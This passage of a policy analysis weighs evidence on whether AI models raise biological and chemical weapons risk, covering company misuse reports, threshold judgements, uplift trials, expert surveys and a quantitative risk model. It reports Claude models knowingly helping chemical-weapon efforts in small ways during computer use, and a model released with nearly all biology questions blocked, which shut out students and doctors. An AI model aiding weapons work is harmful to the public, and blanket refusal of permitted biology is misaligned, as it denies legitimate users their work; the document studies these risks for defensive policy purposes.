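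Better models and more practice could reduce poor prompting and factual mistakes fairly quickly. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised models already make fewer errors with genetic sequences. A lack of physical skill will probably take longer to overcome, unless machines do the work.

### What companies have seen customers do

Tests can't show whether anyone wants this help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the first public account by an AI company of customers whose research could contribute to biological weapons. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

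In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute give the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus properties that could make it more dangerous. In the second, a researcher spent several weeks using two of Anthropic's weaker models to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, someone used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the researchers described mainly medical aims.

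Anthropic writes of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Similar research can lead to vaccines and medicines, and the poxvirus application was explicitly about weakening a virus. The scientists hid their locations, but anyone in those countries has to do that to use Claude, so it is weak evidence of a weapons project. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

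Some of the behaviour is harder to explain innocently. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to be vague in official progress reports about the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins. That could point to a secret programme, but scientists also hide details from rivals, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know the reason.

News reports differed in the strength of their claims. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* refers to research that "could potentially aid" the development of biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed.

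The cases also provide little evidence about uplift. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that its models had given limited help, mostly with clerical work, data analysis and study design. Nobody can say how the other projects would have gone without AI. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. It selected the cases because they were notable and used them to argue for restricting the most capable biological models to vetted users, a policy it already favoured. Anthropic itself says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats.

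The large studies tested novices or people with a little training, but the people whose requests worried Anthropic were specialists with laboratories. If such specialists gain more from AI, as researchers suspect, the large studies have tested the wrong group for assessing the risk of the most harmful weapons.

### Which thresholds the developers treat as crossed

The companies first applied their biological safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because tests could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic training, according to its *System card* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company made a similar decision that July, treating the product as High capability in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice. Bengio and colleagues report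 that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

Google was the exception among the three. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, covered these weapons and concluded that the model had not reached any of Google's critical levels.

Anthropic's wording has since become firmer. Its September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and tighter safeguards. The company now judges that this model has the capabilities at its lower threshold, CB-1, which covers known weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached the same threshold. It considered the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to provide limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, again with some uncertainty.

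By contrast, Anthropic has become less confident that its models fall below the upper threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. It says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked because so many of them could serve either good or harmful ends. Most of the people affected were presumably students, doctors and ordinary researchers.

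*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, called for Anthropic to work with other organisations on new tests for the upper threshold, CB-2, run more tests with human participants and arrange independent risk assessments. According to the review, Anthropic had last added an automated CB-2 test in May 2026, before it released Mythos 5.1. These requests seem reasonable, because the CB-2 decision has larger consequences than the CB-1 decision and depends more on judgement.

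The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, but none in biology or chemistry.

### Why chemical weapons get less testing

Developers usually group chemical and biological weapons together but mostly test biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the tests that companies reported, lists ten tests for Claude Opus 4 under the heading "Bio + Chem". Eight concern biology, the other two are general assessments by experts, and none has chemistry in its name. One of Anthropic's earlier system cards covers chemical risks in less than a page.

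The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 is somewhat broader, because it includes tests of both biological and chemical risk with human participants, but its automated risk tests cover only biology. It also reports results in organic chemistry, but as a measure of useful scientific ability.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports one of the few published findings about chemical weapons. In new tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" while operating a computer. This finding concerns the models' willingness to help, which is different from how useful their help is, because a willing model may add nothing and a model that refuses most requests can still be dangerous on the few it accepts.

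The imbalance probably exists mainly because a pandemic could kill far more people than even a very successful chemical attack. Anthropic calls biological risks "especially concerning" for its purposes, and a company with few specialists has good reason to start with the worst case. Biology also has ready-made tests that several developers use, such as the virology test. Researchers can use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one in a laboratory trial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial for chemistry.

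These are good reasons to test biology first, but they don't justify testing chemistry so little. Terrorists have used chemicals more often than pathogens, and after studying Aum Shinrikyo, Danzig thought that written instructions would help a trained person more in chemistry than in biology. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the model's chemical instruction far more highly than its biological instruction, which is consistent with Danzig's view. The study still found no scientific uplift in chemistry, but it is only one study of one model, and the threshold at which companies must act is the same for both kinds of weapon.

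### Whether any series of results shows a jump

To look for a jump, researchers would have to give the same test to similar people with successive models. The published studies don't allow this comparison. The planning studies found no detectable effect with the models of 2023, roughly a doubling in 2025, and no material uplift in biology or chemistry in 2026. The 2026 result is not a sign that models got worse, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring.

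The two Anthropic trials that produced 1.82 and 1.97 come closest to forming a series, and they show a small rise that could be due to chance. If the next model had scored 2.1, it would have passed Anthropic's signal without any jump. The company's change of mind about its newest models isn't evidence of a jump either, because steady improvement would eventually have led to it.

Written tests become less useful for detecting sudden gains as models improve, because a model already close to full marks cannot score much higher. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement, because only nine people finished the central tasks.

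In the trial, people with AI got further through the tasks but did not finish more often. This fits a capability threshold, since the chain model predicts the same pattern when AI helps with most steps but not the one that limits success. But so few people finished that the pattern could be due to chance, or eight weeks may have been too short for the slower participants.

Repeating the trial with newer models, ideally with the same tasks and many more people, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would be expensive, because the first trial took more than 22,000 hours of paid participants' time. It would also be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then all three companies had released more capable models than the ones most participants had used.

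## The argument that AI will push these weapons past a threshold

Trials with models from 2025 found much larger gains on written tasks than in the laboratory, yet many security specialists expect AI to make biological attacks more likely. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over a hundred national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy percent believed that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most about AI helping less skilled people and states, and more about pandemics than chemical attacks.

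The argument behind this worry needs four premises:

1. A lack of expertise is a binding step for people who might make these weapons.
2. AI will supply the missing expertise, or ease several steps at once.
3. If more people can make these weapons, there will be more attacks.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to make up for this.

### Whether expertise holds attackers back

Hardly anyone denies that a lack of expertise has stopped would-be weapon makers, but people disagree about what kind of expertise was missing. If it was mostly tacit knowledge, a chatbot may not be able to pass much of it on.

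In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea and so create a false sense of security. Their main example is the Norwegian extremist who bombed Oslo in 2011 after doing complex chemical work to build his explosive. They drew on his case and on past efforts to document laboratory procedures to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that language models can put these factors into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

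Their argument has two weak points. The first is that nobody followed the models' advice in a laboratory, so the dialogues don't show what a reader could do with it. The second is the example of the bomber. He is a selected case, because extremists who tried something similar and gave up left no story to study. He also worked with chemicals, and if Danzig was right that chemistry depends less than biology on a feel for the work, the example fits chemical weapons better than biological ones.

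The 2025 laboratory trial provides some evidence for each side. People with AI were no more likely than those without it to finish the central tasks, but many of the people without AI taught themselves a supposedly tacit skill.

Specialists who spoke to Righetti (2025) for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mostly rejected the idea of one decisive obstacle. Many compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, since no single barrier stops everyone and removing one would not let everyone through. This premise is weaker than the one in the list but easier to defend. It also makes a sudden jump in risk less likely, because losing one of several imperfect barriers raises the risk only by some multiple.

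### Whether AI supplies what is missing

The evidence in 2024 supported the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet alone. It added that information is only one part of what an attack requires, because someone must also physically make and release a biological agent before anyone is harmed.

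The finding about information has not held up well, since novices with newer models now do far better on written biology questions than novices with a search engine. The point about the rest of the chain has held up better. The paper also called for research on how access to information affects the likelihood of real harm, but there is still very little.

Biological design tools go beyond existing information because they predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for their potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 in a red category of high concern and 15 in an amber category that calls for case-by-case assessment.

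These ratings describe hazard more than risk. A tool can get a red rating for what skilled users could do with it, even if very few people have the skill. Ratings also go out of date quickly, and RAND is building an observatory that will automatically search for new tools and warn governments about them.

Critics objected that the 40,000 computer-generated poisons might not work in reality. That objection is getting weaker. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team announced a synthetic virus designed with generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum describes a biological model that in 2025 produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which suggested a possible treatment. Trained scientists with laboratories were responsible for both achievements, so they are good evidence that AI can help experts do new things, but they are not evidence that it can replace an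 expert.

The strongest argument for this premise is that several kinds of AI help could become available together, and if AI improved every step of making a weapon, the gains would multiply. An AI agent might choose a design tool, run it, interpret the result and send work to an automated laboratory. Righetti imagines a system that watches a beginner through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen, which would supply some of the physical skill that text leaves out.

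However, nobody has shown this for a whole project, and an automated laboratory's staff can still refuse a customer. The premise is fairly well supported for specialists working on a computer, but it is still a prediction for novices at a laboratory bench.

### Whether more capable people means more attacks

Governments have been able to make biological weapons far more often than they have used them. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War.

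Cross and Carus think this restraint arose because biological weapons have been of little military use and because most of the world condemns them. They think the first reason mattered more, since governments readily give up weapons that seem worthless. The norms against these weapons may also have weakened in recent years, but the number of programmes has not risen. Recent science has changed neither reason much, so Cross and Carus see little cause to expect an arms race.

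Some of the history Cross and Carus describe counts against their argument. Several programmes began because an influential scientist pressed for one, before anyone looked for a military purpose. A striking advance in biology could give such a scientist a persuasive case. Cross and Carus accept that capabilities, even potential ones, can shape what governments want.

The absence of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's programme was. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the misjudgement of the Soviet programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

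The military argument applies less well to individuals. An army has little use for a contagious weapon that may infect its own soldiers, but that risk would not deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately. The main protection against such people is their rarity. Righetti notes that most terrorists want attention or political gains rather than the highest possible death toll, and that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. Doomsday cults and people acting alone may feel less restraint.

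Estimating how many people combine skill with this kind of intent takes a lot of guesswork. In past cases, Righetti found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, or about one attempt a year for every 100 million such graduates. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested a rate ten times higher. Official records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight public cases involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year probably form the intent to use it.

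Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are about ten times as likely to attempt an attack as other science graduates, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. This contradicts the common view that trained people have too much to lose. If he is right, the people AI newly enables are less dangerous on average than those who already have the skills, and attacks would rise more slowly than the number of capable people.

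### Whether defences keep pace

In August 2026, RAND published a plan for stopping AI-assisted biological attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) sorts the plan's nine measures by whether they restrict access to dangerous information, restrict access to materials, look for signs of misuse, or deter people from trying.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains why the plan needs so many safeguards. RAND considered six kinds of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with AI and biology capabilities close to those of the United States. Restrictions on information and materials may stop a person acting alone, but they will mostly fail against a state, which other governments have to deter instead. Some ideological groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. Pooling reports from AI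 companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could also help, because each may see a fragment that means little by itself.

Steph Guerra, the plan's lead author, told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Two weeks later, her article *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) called for layered defences while there was still time to build them. Her statement to Owens allowed for exceptions, and that same September Anthropic judged that its newest model met the company's lower biological threshold.

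There may not be enough time to put these measures in place. According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that researchers had put a lot of work into evaluating the risks of AI in biology but had left the practical steps for reducing them "underdeveloped". Guerra wants only legitimate scientists to have access to the most dangerous biological data, but Owens points out that such restrictions could slow research.

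AI can help defenders too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for American investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, new treatments and tracing the source of an attack. CGSR (2026), a workshop report from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that the technology for a robust defence is now largely available, but that nobody has joined it into one system.

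Others think attackers will gain more than defenders. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about an earlier RAND study, reports that biology now favours the attacker, and that the defenders' one advantage, better access to tools and knowledge, may not last. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that defences depend on physical infrastructure, which grows more slowly than software improves.

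These views conflict less than they seem to. AI may well shorten the search for a vaccine from months to days, but trials, factories and air filters still take time and money. Whether defences keep pace therefore depends more on how early governments pay for them than on the technology.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Righetti's report tries to turn the result of a laboratory trial into an estimate of deaths. It covers one danger only, an individual or very small group that makes a virus and causes an epidemic. It leaves out states, chemical weapons and diseases such as anthrax that hardly spread between people. The model multiplies six factors:

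expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also succeed outside a controlled trial, without anyone stopping them. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti puts this chance at about 20%. D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million.

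In the main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates in a trial to make a known virus. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that such a system would help other people too, and that more people with less training would try once success looked more likely.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
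|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Over ten years, the chance rises from about 1.5% to 10%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, so the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people find new viruses, expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year.

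These figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for the annual chance is 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to 12.75% with AI, so the top of today's range is higher than the central estimate with AI. The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulations, so it differs from the 3,750 that results from multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths.

Multiplying the central estimates still gives a fair idea of where the increase comes from. By this method, the annual chance rises from 0.16% today to 1.1% in the AI scenario, while the share of the risk from biologists with doctorates falls from about three quarters to about a fifth. The chance would rise to 0.7% if AI made people more able but no more willing to try, and to just under 0.3% if only the biologists benefited. So most of the increase depends on AI enabling people with less training, which is where the laboratory evidence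 is weakest. The 2025 trial, which used models from that year, found no sign of a 10-point gain.

Righetti also finds that changes matter more in combination. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million keeps expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000. In the model, expected deaths rise in proportion to each factor throughout, so the result is a steep curve rather than a threshold.

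Eleven reviewers, six of them specialists, gave somewhat lower estimates, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviewers included Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that analysts exaggerate biological threats. But they had read Righetti's draft first, which probably made their estimates closer to his.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed a larger group, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records, without showing them his estimates. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

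Most of the experts surveyed thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now five times their baseline. But they may have assumed that a model this good at the test would also be good at helping people in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial suggests that high scores come well before that ability. The early result shows that the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on the test, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they were right about the danger.

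The survey also asked about safeguards. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading models also stayed proprietary and were protected against users who try to trick them, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would cancel about nine tenths of the increase.

The fivefold and sevenfold rises in the survey and the GovAI model are not independent estimates, because Righetti used the survey's answers as one of his sources. The two also count different events, with different minimum death tolls.

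### A forecast for late 2026

*AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forum post, judged that AI could already help experts obtain known weapons. Its median predictions were that AI would be able to help novices obtain known weapons by late 2025, help experts develop novel ones by late 2026, and help novices develop novel ones by early 2028.

The prediction about novices looks roughly right if one trusts the companies. By mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models could help novices, and Anthropic made a firmer judgement in September 2026. No published laboratory trial has confirmed the prediction.

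For novel weapons, the post named two signs to look for. The first was credible reports of new biological discoveries that AI had made possible, and there have been several. Besides the report of the Stanford virus, there is Owens's report that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in making drugs. The second sign was a developer reporting that its model had reached the relevant threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported that a model has reached the company's upper threshold for biology.

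The forecast was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong by early December 2026. The answer depends partly on wording, since many models would have met a literal reading of Anthropic's old upper threshold. The post's author anticipated this problem and asked what "significant support" means. The late 2026 date also relied partly on how quickly AI was improving at software tasks, which the author called a very weak proxy for biological ability.

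### If one of the premises fails

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the risk will rise. A capability threshold also requires the help to arrive suddenly or reach a great many people at once. The release of a new AI model could do that, but no measurement of a real project has shown it so far.

If a lack of expertise is not what limits attacks, something else must explain why they are so rare. The most likely explanation is that few people want to carry them out, and better advice would change little while that remained true. Specialists would still be a concern, because they already have the practical skills and are limited by what they know how to design, which is the limit that AI design tools address.

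If a lack of expertise does keep people from making these weapons, but AI cannot supply that expertise, most of the reason for keeping novices away from chatbots disappears. Automated laboratories could remove the same obstacle by doing the physical work, so there would still be reason to monitor their customers.

The number of attempts might also not rise even if more people become capable of an attack, but the few who would have tried anyway would still be more likely to succeed. This is close to the version of Righetti's model in which only the biologists benefit and the risk nearly doubles.

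Even if every step of the argument holds for chemical weapons, easier manufacture might bring more attacks on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack, but not millions of deaths, because a chemical attack has no equivalent of the epidemic in Righetti's model.

Governments can do more to make the premise about defences false than they can with the other premises. If they succeed, attackers may become much more capable while the overall risk stays close to its current level, as the surveyed experts expected. But that estimate assumed that the leading models would stay proprietary. If anyone could download an equally capable model, keeping the risk down would depend much more on DNA screening.
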